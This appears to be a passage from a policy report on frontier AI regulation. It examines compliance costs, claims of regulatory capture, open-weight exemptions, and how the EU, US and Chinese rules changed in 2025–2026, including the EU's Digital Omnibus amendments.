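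The chatbots' estimates were not based on observing any company do this work, so their agreement or disagreement is weak evidence. Official estimates also have a poor record. In a 2018 review cited by Rinehart, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found one estimate that was as much as $270 million too low and another that was more than 12 million hours too high. Settling the matter would require companies to record the hours they spend complying with the state laws and let outsiders check those records.

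### Security and delay

Protecting model weights may cost more than all the paperwork, but there is no independent figure for it. RAND has defined five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states. According to Belfield, as of September 2024 no company had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. The cost of a legal duty to protect weights is hard to isolate because companies already have reason to guard a model that cost hundreds of millions to build.

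The cost of delay depends on what the new model would earn. If a developer expects a model to add $2 billion in annual revenue, a government review that delays its release by 30 days would reduce revenue by about $164 million, far more than any of the audits above would cost. The lost profit would be smaller, because the company saves the cost of serving customers during the delay and some of them will buy later. But if a rival releases a similar model in the meantime, some may never come back.

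Developers can avoid much of this cost by letting the government test a model while they finish their own checks, so the American framework's 30 days of access need not add 30 days to the schedule. A review with the same tests would cost much more if it began only when everything else was ready.

### Fixed costs and the revenue limit

If safety staff, legal advice and an audit cost $5 million a year, a developer with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.01% of its revenue on them, while one with revenue of $50 million spends 10%, which may be its entire profit.

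California and New York deal with this by limiting their main duties to developers with at least about $500 million in annual revenue. If the whole $5 million came from those duties, the smaller firm's burden would fall to zero. In practice some of it would remain, because every frontier developer in New York must publish a transparency report, whatever its revenue (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Companies that only build products on other developers' models are exempt from the law.

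Compliance costs also jump at the limit. A developer earning $499 million pays nothing in this example, while one earning $501 million pays the full $5 million, or 1% of revenue. If both keep 10% of their revenue as profit before compliance costs, crossing the limit cuts profit from about $50 million to $45 million. The company's revenue would have to grow to about $550 million to make up the difference, so it might put off a sale or a merger. Developers get some warning, because New York counts the previous year's revenue. Adding a few duties at each of several revenue levels would make the jump smaller but the law more complicated.

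Revenue is also an imperfect measure of what a company can afford. A start-up may sell very little while spending billions of dollars of investors' money on training. The EU's systemic-risk duties apply to a model regardless of its developer's revenue, so they would cover such a start-up, but they also give no relief to a developer with less money.

### Meeting three sets of rules

A developer that sells in the United States, the EU and China doesn't necessarily pay for compliance three times. Within the United States, one safety framework can largely serve for both California and New York. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the two states' laws as identical in scope apart from a few qualifications.

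The EU's code overlaps with these laws too. Brundage and colleagues judge that the code and both state laws fully cover information security, and that the code also fully covers deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour, which the state laws cover partly. A company that has complied with the code can reuse much of that work in California and New York, though it still has to meet their separate reporting deadlines.

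Chinese approval requires a different kind of work because it depends largely on what a chatbot writes. The minimum human review is fairly cheap. If reviewers spent two minutes on each of 4,000 training texts and 1,000 answers, the review would take about 167 hours, or a month's work for one person. Training the model to discuss Chinese politics in acceptable terms and keeping its tests up to date cost more. A company may end up maintaining a separate version for China, with its own safety tests.

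No independent estimate covers the cost of all three regimes together, but a simple calculation shows what developers could save under mutual recognition, where each government accepts tests done for another. Suppose a capability test costs $1 million and each jurisdiction also requires $500,000 of local work, such as legal advice and filings. A developer would pay $4.5 million if all three jurisdictions demanded their own test. If they all accepted the same test, it would pay $2.5 million, or 44% less.

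Today's saving would be smaller because China's chatbot approval does not require a test for cyber or biological capabilities, which leaves at most two capability tests to merge. Merging them would cut the total from $3.5 million to $2.5 million, or by 29%. This assumes Europe would accept the result of a classified American test whose method it cannot examine.

Saving time could be worth much more. If three governments each took 30 days to test a model, one after another, a single test recognised by all three would bring the release forward by 60 days. For the model with $2 billion of extra annual revenue, that would add about $329 million in sales. Running the reviews at the same time would save most of that time without requiring governments to recognise each other's tests.

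Companies can also save money by keeping one set of records for several regimes. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) matches its tests to the relevant parts of the AI Act, the EU's code and selected international standards. A developer could then run a test once and use the result for several of them, though each authority could still reject it. That freedom has some value, because if every government relied on the same test, a mistake in it could let a dangerous model through everywhere.

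## Do the rules protect established developers from smaller rivals?

Fixed compliance costs take a far larger share of revenue from a small developer than from a large one. Critics of AI regulation argue that established developers exploit this. These companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models, so officials drafting a rule have to ask them for advice. The companies can then recommend tests, security measures and audits that they already have but a smaller rival would have to set up from scratch. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that lawmakers depend most on such advice when a technology changes quickly and a few firms hold most of the knowledge and resources, as in AI.

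### How a rule can work against rivals

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He reasoned that a politically influential industry would want rules instead of money because newcomers could claim a share of any subsidy, whereas control over entry keeps them out. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Economists call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article.

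Rules can benefit established firms even when no agency bars anyone from the market. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Salop and Scheffman showed that a dominant firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by enough. The rivals produce less, the price goes up and the dominant firm earns more on each sale. One of their examples is a compulsory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

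Their model shows how large the difference has to be. If the dominant firm keeps its output the same, the price rises by

c ÷ (1 + d ÷ (s × f))

where c is the small firms' extra cost for each additional unit and f is their share of the market. The other two terms are elasticities: d measures how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price rises, and s how strongly small firms expand. Suppose small firms have 40% of the market, d is 1 and s is 2. A rule that costs them $9 per unit then raises the price by $4, so the dominant firm gains if the rule costs it less than $4 per unit.

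The formula applies to costs that rise with output. Hviid and Olczak write in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that most earlier work also focused on such costs. But much of the cost of complying with AI rules is fixed. Writing a safety framework doesn't make it more expensive to answer another customer's question, so a small developer that has paid for one has no reason to charge more, though it has less money to train its next model. An established developer would therefore benefit mainly if the cost drove smaller firms out of the market or deterred them from entering.

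But a rule can favour large firms and still be worth having. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman, safety tests for new drugs and the American banking reforms of 2010. Large companies can bear the costs of both more easily than small ones, and many small banks closed after the reforms. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues use the term "capture" only when industry influence produces a result that harms the public interest.

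If established developers had captured the AI rules in Stigler's sense, they would support the rules, the rules would cover their smaller competitors, and some of those competitors would leave the market or never enter it.

### What the companies asked for

Anthropic comes closest to fitting the theory, because it opposes a federal override of state AI laws unless the federal law is at least as strong. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as the White House's "AI czar", accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said it was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

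Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the accusation, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

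Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture doesn't fit California's SB 53 well, because start-ups fall below the revenue threshold for the law's main duties. He would have a better case if many states passed conflicting laws without such a threshold. Accusations of capture can also be self-serving. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations made by companies, and the companies a venture capitalist invests in may benefit from having no rules.

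Other prominent figures in the industry have spent heavily to stop state laws. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) describes Leading the Future, a super PAC, or political fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections. It had raised over $100 million from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. An affiliated group announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal law to replace state rules. OpenAI also wants such a law. Meta, which had refused to sign the EU's code of practice, launched two super PACs of its own.

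The RAISE Act is aimed mainly at large developers. If it protected OpenAI from smaller competitors, Brockman would have had a financial reason to support the act's sponsor.

Spending on lobbying is much smaller but has grown quickly. From July to September 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million in federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a quarterly record for each company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The three figures total $5.79 million. The $7.5 million in the headline comes from a campaign group, and the totals differ because the companies use different accounting methods. At the $5.79 million rate, the three companies would need more than four years to spend what Leading the Future had raised by November 2025. In the same quarter of 2023, Anthropic reported at least $50,000 and Meta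 $5.1 million, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter (UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*, 2026).

The sums spent on lobbying don't show what the companies wanted. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a company that lists a bill in its filing may have supported or opposed any part of it. Anthropic's list includes export controls and child safety, while OpenAI's includes cybersecurity evaluations and antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors. Such protection could help developers warn one another about dangerous flaws, but competition authorities would have to make sure the companies did not also discuss prices or release dates.

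The companies are trying to stop tougher regulation and to influence the rules on data centres and model testing, according to the Financial Times, as cited in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026), also citing the Financial Times, reports that they had already failed to persuade Congress to ban state AI rules.

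The clearest figures for Europe are on access to officials. Industry accounted for 77% of the registered meetings that senior European Commission members held on AI in 2023, according to a Corporate Europe Observatory count cited by Wei and colleagues. Their interviewees also described attempts to weaken the AI Act by raising its compute threshold, so that it covered fewer advanced models, and by widening its exemption for open-source models.

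In early 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for developers of general-purpose models. Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition. One said that developers were not trying to build barriers because their products were not yet commercially successful, a reason that is much weaker now. Another thought that regulatory barriers were irrelevant compared with the cost of billion-dollar training runs.

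Later research is consistent with this. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), found 249 instances of what they consider capture mechanisms in 100 news articles. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which is an argument for fewer rules. They did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and news reports are more likely to cover a public fight against a bill than quiet advice on its wording. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central government regulator partly because of the danger of capture, but acknowledges that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new barriers.

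A former congressional staffer suggested to Wei and colleagues that a large company may support regulation to make its existing practices law, so that it spends nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up. SB 53 could work this way, because several large developers had already published the kind of safety framework it requires. But that requirement applies only to companies above a revenue threshold, so the competitors that would have to catch up are other large companies.

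### Which developers the rules cover

The rules differ in whether they apply to small developers and in whether officials can keep a product off the market.

| Rule | Are small developers covered? | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| California's and New York's frontier AI laws | Only by lighter duties, if they train a frontier model | No general power to refuse one in advance |
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Yes, regardless of revenue | The Commission can restrict or recall a model |
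| US federal framework | Size does not matter, but open-weight models are excluded | Not formally, though officials have restricted releases |
| China's registration of public AI services | Yes | Yes |

The state laws are the hardest to reconcile with regulatory capture. Governments often use thresholds to spare small firms. Bommasani and colleagues cite an American labour law that exempts businesses with annual revenue below $500,000 from record-keeping, and the stricter supervision of banks with at least $250 billion in assets. But they warn against defining frontier developers by the usual measures of company size. Even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by number of employees, and a small company can build an influential and risky model, as DeepSeek did.

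A revenue limit therefore protects competition but sacrifices some safety. A developer with 60 employees and $10 million in revenue could train a model that finds software flaws as well as the market leader's does, yet escape the main duties in both states. A law could instead base its threshold on the cost of training the model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set that threshold at $100 million. It would have covered a well-funded start-up with no sales but missed a dangerous model that was cheap to train.

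China's rules cover small companies, and so do the EU's rules for high-risk systems. But many of the small firms under the EU's rules sell specialised products, such as software for ranking job applicants, and may be customers of the frontier developers rather than rivals. Although the rules can still hurt these firms, OpenAI would gain little if one of them closed.

The American federal framework most resembles Stigler's airline board. Its definition of a covered model is unpublished, and officials approved some of the partners for GPT-5.6 one by one. A small developer without contacts in Washington might not know how to satisfy those officials. So far, though, the known restrictions have applied to Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that a system captured by industry would be expected to protect.

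### Evidence from the EU's data protection law

It is too early to tell whether the American and European AI rules drive companies out of the market. The closest precedent is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and limits how organisations may use personal data.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), recorded which vendors supplied more than 27,000 leading websites with tools for purposes such as advertising and measuring audiences, before and after the law took effect. One week afterwards, the websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration rose by 17%.

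The researchers measured concentration by squaring each vendor's market share and adding the results. If three vendors have 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the total is 2,500 + 900 + 400, or 3,800. Shares of 60%, 25% and 15% give 4,450, which is 17% more. A rise of this size can therefore mean a substantial gain for the leader without any vendor going out of business.

Facebook and Google benefited most from the GDPR, according to *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of research on the law. This is an awkward result for a privacy law, since both companies depended heavily on tracking people.

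A one-week change may not last, but a study of website traffic found a longer-lasting one. *The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (2021) divided websites into ten groups by popularity and compared how their traffic changed after the GDPR. Less popular sites did worse, so traffic became more concentrated among the popular ones. This concentration was greatest three to nine months after the law took effect and was still present after a year and a half.

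In mobile apps, by contrast, *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found no large effect on how trackers from outside companies were distributed among apps in Google's UK app store. The tracker market was already highly concentrated, though some small, specialised trackers had gained fairly high shares. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), which reviews the wider research, concludes only that the GDPR may have increased concentration.

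These studies are better evidence of how customers behave than of what compliance costs. Johnson and colleagues describe websites choosing which vendors to keep, and a website may trust Google's lawyers more than those of a vendor it barely knows. A bank choosing an AI supplier could reason the same way even if the law exempted the smaller supplier, so exemptions may not be enough to protect small firms. A small developer might do better to get a certificate voluntarily, if it can afford one.

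The comparison is weak in other respects. The GDPR applies to organisations of almost every size, whereas the American state laws put their main duties on large developers. A website can also drop an advertising tool in a minute, but a hospital that has built its records system around a model would need months to replace it. The GDPR evidence is therefore more relevant to the EU's high-risk rules, which cover many small suppliers, than to laws for a handful of frontier developers.

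### Chips and capital are larger barriers

Compliance is only a small part of the cost of a frontier model. If it added $10 million to a $990 million training run, few companies would be able to afford the run but not the compliance. Repealing a safety law would also not change the concentration that Birhane and colleagues describe, in which a few companies control so much of the data, computing power, expertise and money that researchers struggle to do critical work on AI without them.

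Compliance costs are a greater concern for cheaper models. A company that only adapts an existing model may spend more on lawyers than on computing for training. Whether the rules burden such a company depends on how they divide responsibility between the original developer and those who modify the model.

The charge that the rules protect established developers is weak at the frontier. Most of those developers have tried to limit binding rules, the American state laws largely exempt small developers, and the cost of computing power keeps out far more competitors than the cost of compliance. The charge is more convincing for Europe's high-risk products, where fixed costs are large relative to a small firm's sales and customers may prefer a well-known supplier.

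### Open-weight developers

A rule can exclude open-weight release as well as small companies. The AI Act partly avoids this through an exemption for free and open-source models. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets others use, change and redistribute it, and must publish its parameters and information about its design and use. A licence that forbids commercial use would probably not qualify, even if anyone could download the model.

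Under the exemption in Article 53 of the Act, the developer of a general-purpose model need not keep technical documentation for the authorities or prepare separate documentation for companies that build on the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. If a model has 100 billion active parameters, training it on 16 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the developer can normally use the exemption. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the Act's threshold. The developer must then meet both the two documentation duties and the extra duties for systemic risk, unless it successfully contests the classification.

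Some of these duties are much harder for an open-weight developer to meet. A company that runs its own model can see suspicious requests, close a customer's account and replace a faulty version overnight. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, other people can run it on their own computers without telling anyone. Bommasani and colleagues note that developers of open models may lack information about the models' effects, so governments may need other ways to monitor the market. The Commission can order a recall, but the developer can only remove its own copy and ask others to delete theirs.

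Salop and Scheffman's compulsory product standard could work this way in AI. A rule that every developer must be able to cut off abusive users would cost OpenAI almost nothing, because it already controls access to its main models. An open-weight developer could comply only by giving up open release. The rule might still be justified, because a dangerous model that nobody can withdraw is a greater risk than one its developer can switch off. But it would favour closed developers even if nobody intended it to.

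Mistral shows that a smaller company can shape the rules too. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who joined the company and lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted it. Stigler's theory allows for this, because small firms often have more influence in politics than in the market. When the United States limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest received 3.8%. Mistral could also present itself as a European alternative to American companies, an appeal to national interest that Wei and colleagues' European interviewees had noticed.

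Mistral later signed the EU's code of practice. It can use the exemption for open models below the systemic-risk threshold, but an open model above the threshold would be subject to the full duties. The company would then have to choose between publishing a model it could no longer control and selling access to it, as its larger American competitors do.

Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek's V3 can stay well below the EU's threshold. If such a model's licence qualified for the exemption, its developer would have only the ordinary duties that the exemption leaves in place, unless the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk. If the developer left the European market after such a designation, companies in the EU could keep running copies they had already downloaded, and the Commission would have to deal with those companies instead.

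The American framework favours developers of open models even more, because it reviews only closed ones. An established American company can therefore face a 30-day review while a Chinese competitor publishes a model of similar ability without one. If established companies had captured the rules, we would expect the opposite, and the American companies now have a reason to seek changes. According to PYMNTS, rules on whether developers make their models' parameters public are already among the main subjects of AI lobbying in Washington.

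A rule for open models could require testing before publication. Open and closed developers can both do this, though small ones may need help paying for it. Only closed developers could comply if the rule instead required continuous control over every user.

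## Has rivalry between the powers weakened the rules?

American AI companies have a commercial reason to want looser rules when Chinese competitors can publish similar models without a federal review. Governments may reason the same way. Suppose testing a new model for dangerous abilities takes three months. If the United States and China both require the test, neither gains an advantage, but if only one does, the other's developers gain three months. The result may be a race to the bottom, in which each government drops the test for fear of falling behind, even if both would prefer that everyone tested.

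The Brussels effect predicts the opposite. A loose rule at home changes little if companies already meet a stricter European one everywhere.

The race argument applies better to rules on building models than to rules on selling them. A country that restricts training handicaps its own developers in every market. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who sells in the EU, so loosening it gives Mistral no advantage over OpenAI there. Looser rules could still help European companies that put AI into machines or use it in their offices.

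### Does the Brussels effect work for AI models?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, gave the effect its name. In her 2020 book *The Brussels Effect* she sets out five conditions for one jurisdiction's rules to spread through the market:

- Its market is so large that companies do not want to lose it.
- Its regulators have the expertise and the powers to enforce the rules.
- It chooses strict rules.
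- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move abroad, such as sales to consumers, rather than to something mobile, such as capital.
- Companies cannot cheaply make a separate version for each market.

The EU has about 450 million consumers and binding duties for frontier developers, so it meets the conditions on size and strictness. Its capacity to enforce is less certain. By May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had tested Claude Mythos Preview, while the European Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's market is much smaller than the EU's, so size alone did not determine who got access. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August, and by September it had access to Anthropic's strongest model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's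 most powerful model, months later* (2026).

European consumers cannot easily move to another market, but developers can withhold models from the EU or release them there late. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute, studied 375 language models released between June 2018 and May 2026. At least 11% of the releases by companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, according to tportal's *Zašto Europa kaska za SAD-om?*. In Britain the figure was 7%. Meta withheld or delayed 26% of its releases in the EU, and Anthropic's web app for Claude 3 Opus arrived there 71 days late.

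Regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases of delay or non-release. The main regulatory obstacle was data protection law, especially for models that handle images, sound or live video. Britain's data protection law is almost the same as the EU's, and GovAI attributes their different outcomes to tougher enforcement and slower legal guidance in the EU. The study ends before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, so it provides little evidence of their effect.

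Most releases reached Europe on time, and staying away is expensive. If a model adds $2 billion in annual revenue and a fifth of that comes from Europe, a 71-day delay there costs about $78 million in sales. A developer would pay a sizeable compliance bill to avoid that. But the companies that delayed showed how developers can escape the Brussels effect, by releasing the American version first and dealing with European law afterwards.

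Bradford's last condition holds for only some parts of a model. A rule about training data can force a developer to train a second model or use the European one everywhere, because removing the data's influence after training is difficult. The developer also needs to run a safety test only once. But if a rule covers a voice feature, the developer can switch the feature off for European customers at almost no cost. The Brussels effect should therefore be stronger for training, testing and security than for the features that customers see.

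*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the AI Act may still apply to models that a company never releases publicly. If the Commission and the courts accept that view, developers will gain less by avoiding European customers.

Companies show some signs of carrying European rules abroad, but most of these signs have another explanation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers both the EU's code and California's law, yet OpenAI had a safety framework before either existed. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for third-party evaluators and for permission to coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Europe had put much of this into law in August 2025, and notes that Amodei did not mention it. The resemblance between his proposals and the European rules is poor evidence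 of influence, because developers and European officials were drawing on the same safety research.

### What the EU changed in 2026

The strongest evidence for a race to the bottom is the European Union's Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026. Its largest change was to delay the duties for high-risk systems. Duties for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring were delayed by 16 months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. Providers of generative AI systems already on the market also got four more months to mark the systems' output as artificial.

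Other changes have no end date. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. The definition of a safety component became narrower, so AI that only makes a machine more convenient to use is less likely to count as high-risk. Machinery moved from the Act's main requirements to the EU's machinery law, although the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028.

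The regulation also made the Act stricter. It banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. These bans have applied since 2 December 2026 and can cover a general image generator that lacks adequate safeguards. The AI Office gained sole authority over many systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models, and over AI in the largest online platforms. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that a company supplying AI components to the maker of a high-risk system can now be fined for failing to provide the necessary information and help.

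The regulation did not change the eight existing bans, the duties for general-purpose models or the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Europe therefore postponed rules for the users and makers of specialised software but kept its rules for frontier developers.

*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent information site, lists 11 changes, of which six relax the law, three tighten it, and two are hard to classify. This tally is only a rough measure because it omits the move of machinery and counts a 16-month delay the same as a new set of codes for certifiers.

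### Are the changes mostly cosmetic?

Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She considers the Act too demanding on high-risk systems and argues that Brussels has only gained time. Her description holds for a company that will have to meet nearly the same requirements in December 2027 instead of August 2026. *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026), a statement by the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, made a similar complaint.

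The delay has practical consequences for the people the rules protect. While the proposal was under discussion, Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch told Kroet that a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, but a rejected applicant must wait another 16 months for the Act's requirements on data quality and human oversight.

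Some products may escape those requirements for much longer. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Software for ranking job applicants that went on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years, whereas under the old timetable it would have had to comply from its first day on sale. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Most AI developers update their products often, so the exemption may not last long for many of them, but the postponement gives them a reason to launch early and avoid large changes.

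### Why Europe loosened its high-risk rules

The European Union said it postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. This was true, since even EN 18286, the first harmonised standard, missed the original deadline. Europe could have postponed the duties for this reason even if the United States and China had no AI industry.

But the Commission was partly responsible for the delay. It missed a 2 February deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and Mondaq's *Europe's AI Rulebook Is Taking Shape, But The Technology Is Not Waiting* (2026) attributes this largely to work on the amendments. The Commission had still not issued the final guidelines in November. Late standards also cannot explain why the duty to train staff was weakened, because a company can teach its employees about AI without a European standard.

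Concern about competitiveness explains that change better. In a 2024 report on the EU's economy, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned that excessive regulation could hold back European companies "compared to other blocs", according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026). His argument appeals to rivalry, but it is about the whole economy rather than frontier AI.

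The Commission estimated that its proposed changes to the AI Act would save companies up to €429.5 million a year. Of that, €222.75 million (52%) came from removing the duty on staff training, which had nothing to do with late standards. The new timetable accounted for between €68 million and €204 million. The actual saving is probably smaller, because the final law weakened the training duty for companies instead of removing it as the Commission had proposed. The Commission carried out no separate impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical, so there is no official estimate of the protection lost.

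Industry lobbied hard, with mixed results. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 for the high-risk rules, and the final law contains both. But the Commission had already proposed them as the latest possible dates, so their adoption is weak evidence of CCIA's influence. The Commission also proposed giving existing systems six extra months to comply with the rules on marking AI-generated content. CCIA wanted twelve, but the final law gave four. Lawmakers also restored a simpler version of a duty to register some systems that providers consider not to be high-risk.

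Industry's clearest success was on machinery. In March 2026 several business organisations asked lawmakers to deal with AI through the existing laws for each product. The final regulation did this for machinery but not for medical devices. The main beneficiaries include European manufacturers, which suggests that American technology companies were not alone in weakening the Act.

### How much did American trade pressure matter?

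In March 2025, lawmakers who had helped write the AI Act feared that the EU would weaken it under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration (Meyer (2025), *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*). The best evidence that they were right is a senior EU official's remark, shortly before the Commission published its proposal, that the EU had been "engaging" with the administration on adjustments to the Act (The Irish Times (2025), *EU set to water down landmark AI Act*). This shows that the two sides talked, but not that the Commission changed any provision as a result. EU officials were also wary of provoking Trump, who could have cut off intelligence or weapons for Ukraine.

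American threats mostly concerned other laws. The US government objects mainly to the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of the largest platforms, and the Digital Services Act, which covers harmful content online. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick hinted that the US would lower its steel tariffs only if Europe loosened its digital rules, according to Mondaq's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations*. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European services and named possible targets, including the AI developer Mistral (Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*).

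Europe kept enforcing those laws. Shortly before that threat, it had fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million, and Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, criticised the fine (Bloomberg Government's *Greer 'Disappointed' in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025)). On 23 July 2026 it fined Google €890 million, and the next day Trump announced an investigation into European trade practices, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This was too late to influence the AI amendments, which the European Parliament had approved on 16 June. Washington based the tariffs it proposed for European goods in November on manufacturing overcapacity, not digital rules (The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!*).

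The content of the amendments also suggests that American pressure was not the main cause of the delay. The duties for general-purpose models fall heavily on American developers, and Europe left them in place and began to enforce them. A government that wanted above all to please Washington would have eased those duties first. American pressure may have made a delay more attractive to the Commission, but late standards and complaints from European industry were enough to cause one.

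### Where rules became stricter

Europe's two new bans followed an incident in early 2026, when an AI assistant on a major social platform produced sexualised deepfakes, including images of minors. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the tool, and the EU opened formal proceedings. The Commission's November 2025 proposal had not included the bans. The Council and the Parliament both added them in March 2026, while Washington was threatening Europe over its digital rules.

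At first, the US government cited rivalry as a reason for fewer rules. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws presented differing state rules as a risk in the global AI race, according to Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap*. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating model development. Then the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview led to Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary testing before release.

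New capabilities explain the timing of the testing order, but rivalry may also have contributed. Commercial rivalry pushes officials towards fewer rules, while military rivalry can push them towards more control. The American framework reflects both pressures, because testing is voluntary but a security agency carries it out.

Domestic politics better explains the state laws. California and New York borrowed from the revoked federal order and from the companies' own safety frameworks, so neither simply copied the EU. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* describes a "New California Effect", in which California's laws on data and AI gain influence beyond the state. A developer may therefore follow the same strict rules everywhere because of its home state rather than Europe.

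China also added rules while trying to catch up with American developers. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content, and an amendment that took effect in January 2026 brought AI into the national Cybersecurity Law. In April ten government departments called for ethics committees in organisations that work on AI. TC260 expanded its Governance Framework with each version and responded to recent incidents with agents in the third. These additions don't fit a simple race to the bottom, but the binding rules mostly concern content and public services, which the Communist Party has its own reasons to control, and they do little to slow the training of stronger models. China's record is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a safety rule that delayed its developers by several months.

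| Date | Change | Direction | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | US: Trump revokes the order on reporting large models | Looser | Freeing AI from government constraints |
| 2 August 2025 | EU: duties for general-purpose models begin | Stricter | Timetable from 2024 |
| September 2025 | China: labels on AI-generated content become compulsory | Stricter | Transparency and traceability |
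| 11 December 2025 | US: Trump orders challenges to state AI laws | Looser | The global AI race |
| 1 January 2026 | US: California's frontier AI law takes effect | Stricter | Transparency about catastrophic risks |
| 2 June 2026 | US: Trump orders voluntary testing before release | Stricter | Cybersecurity |
| 27 July 2026 | EU: high-risk duties postponed | Looser | Late standards and national authorities |
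| 27 July 2026 | EU: two new bans enacted | Stricter | Spread of sexual images without consent and of child abuse material |
| 2 August 2026 | EU: enforcement begins for general-purpose models | Stricter | Timetable from 2024 |
| 14 September 2026 | China: Governance Framework 3.0 | Stricter, but not binding | New risks, especially from agents |

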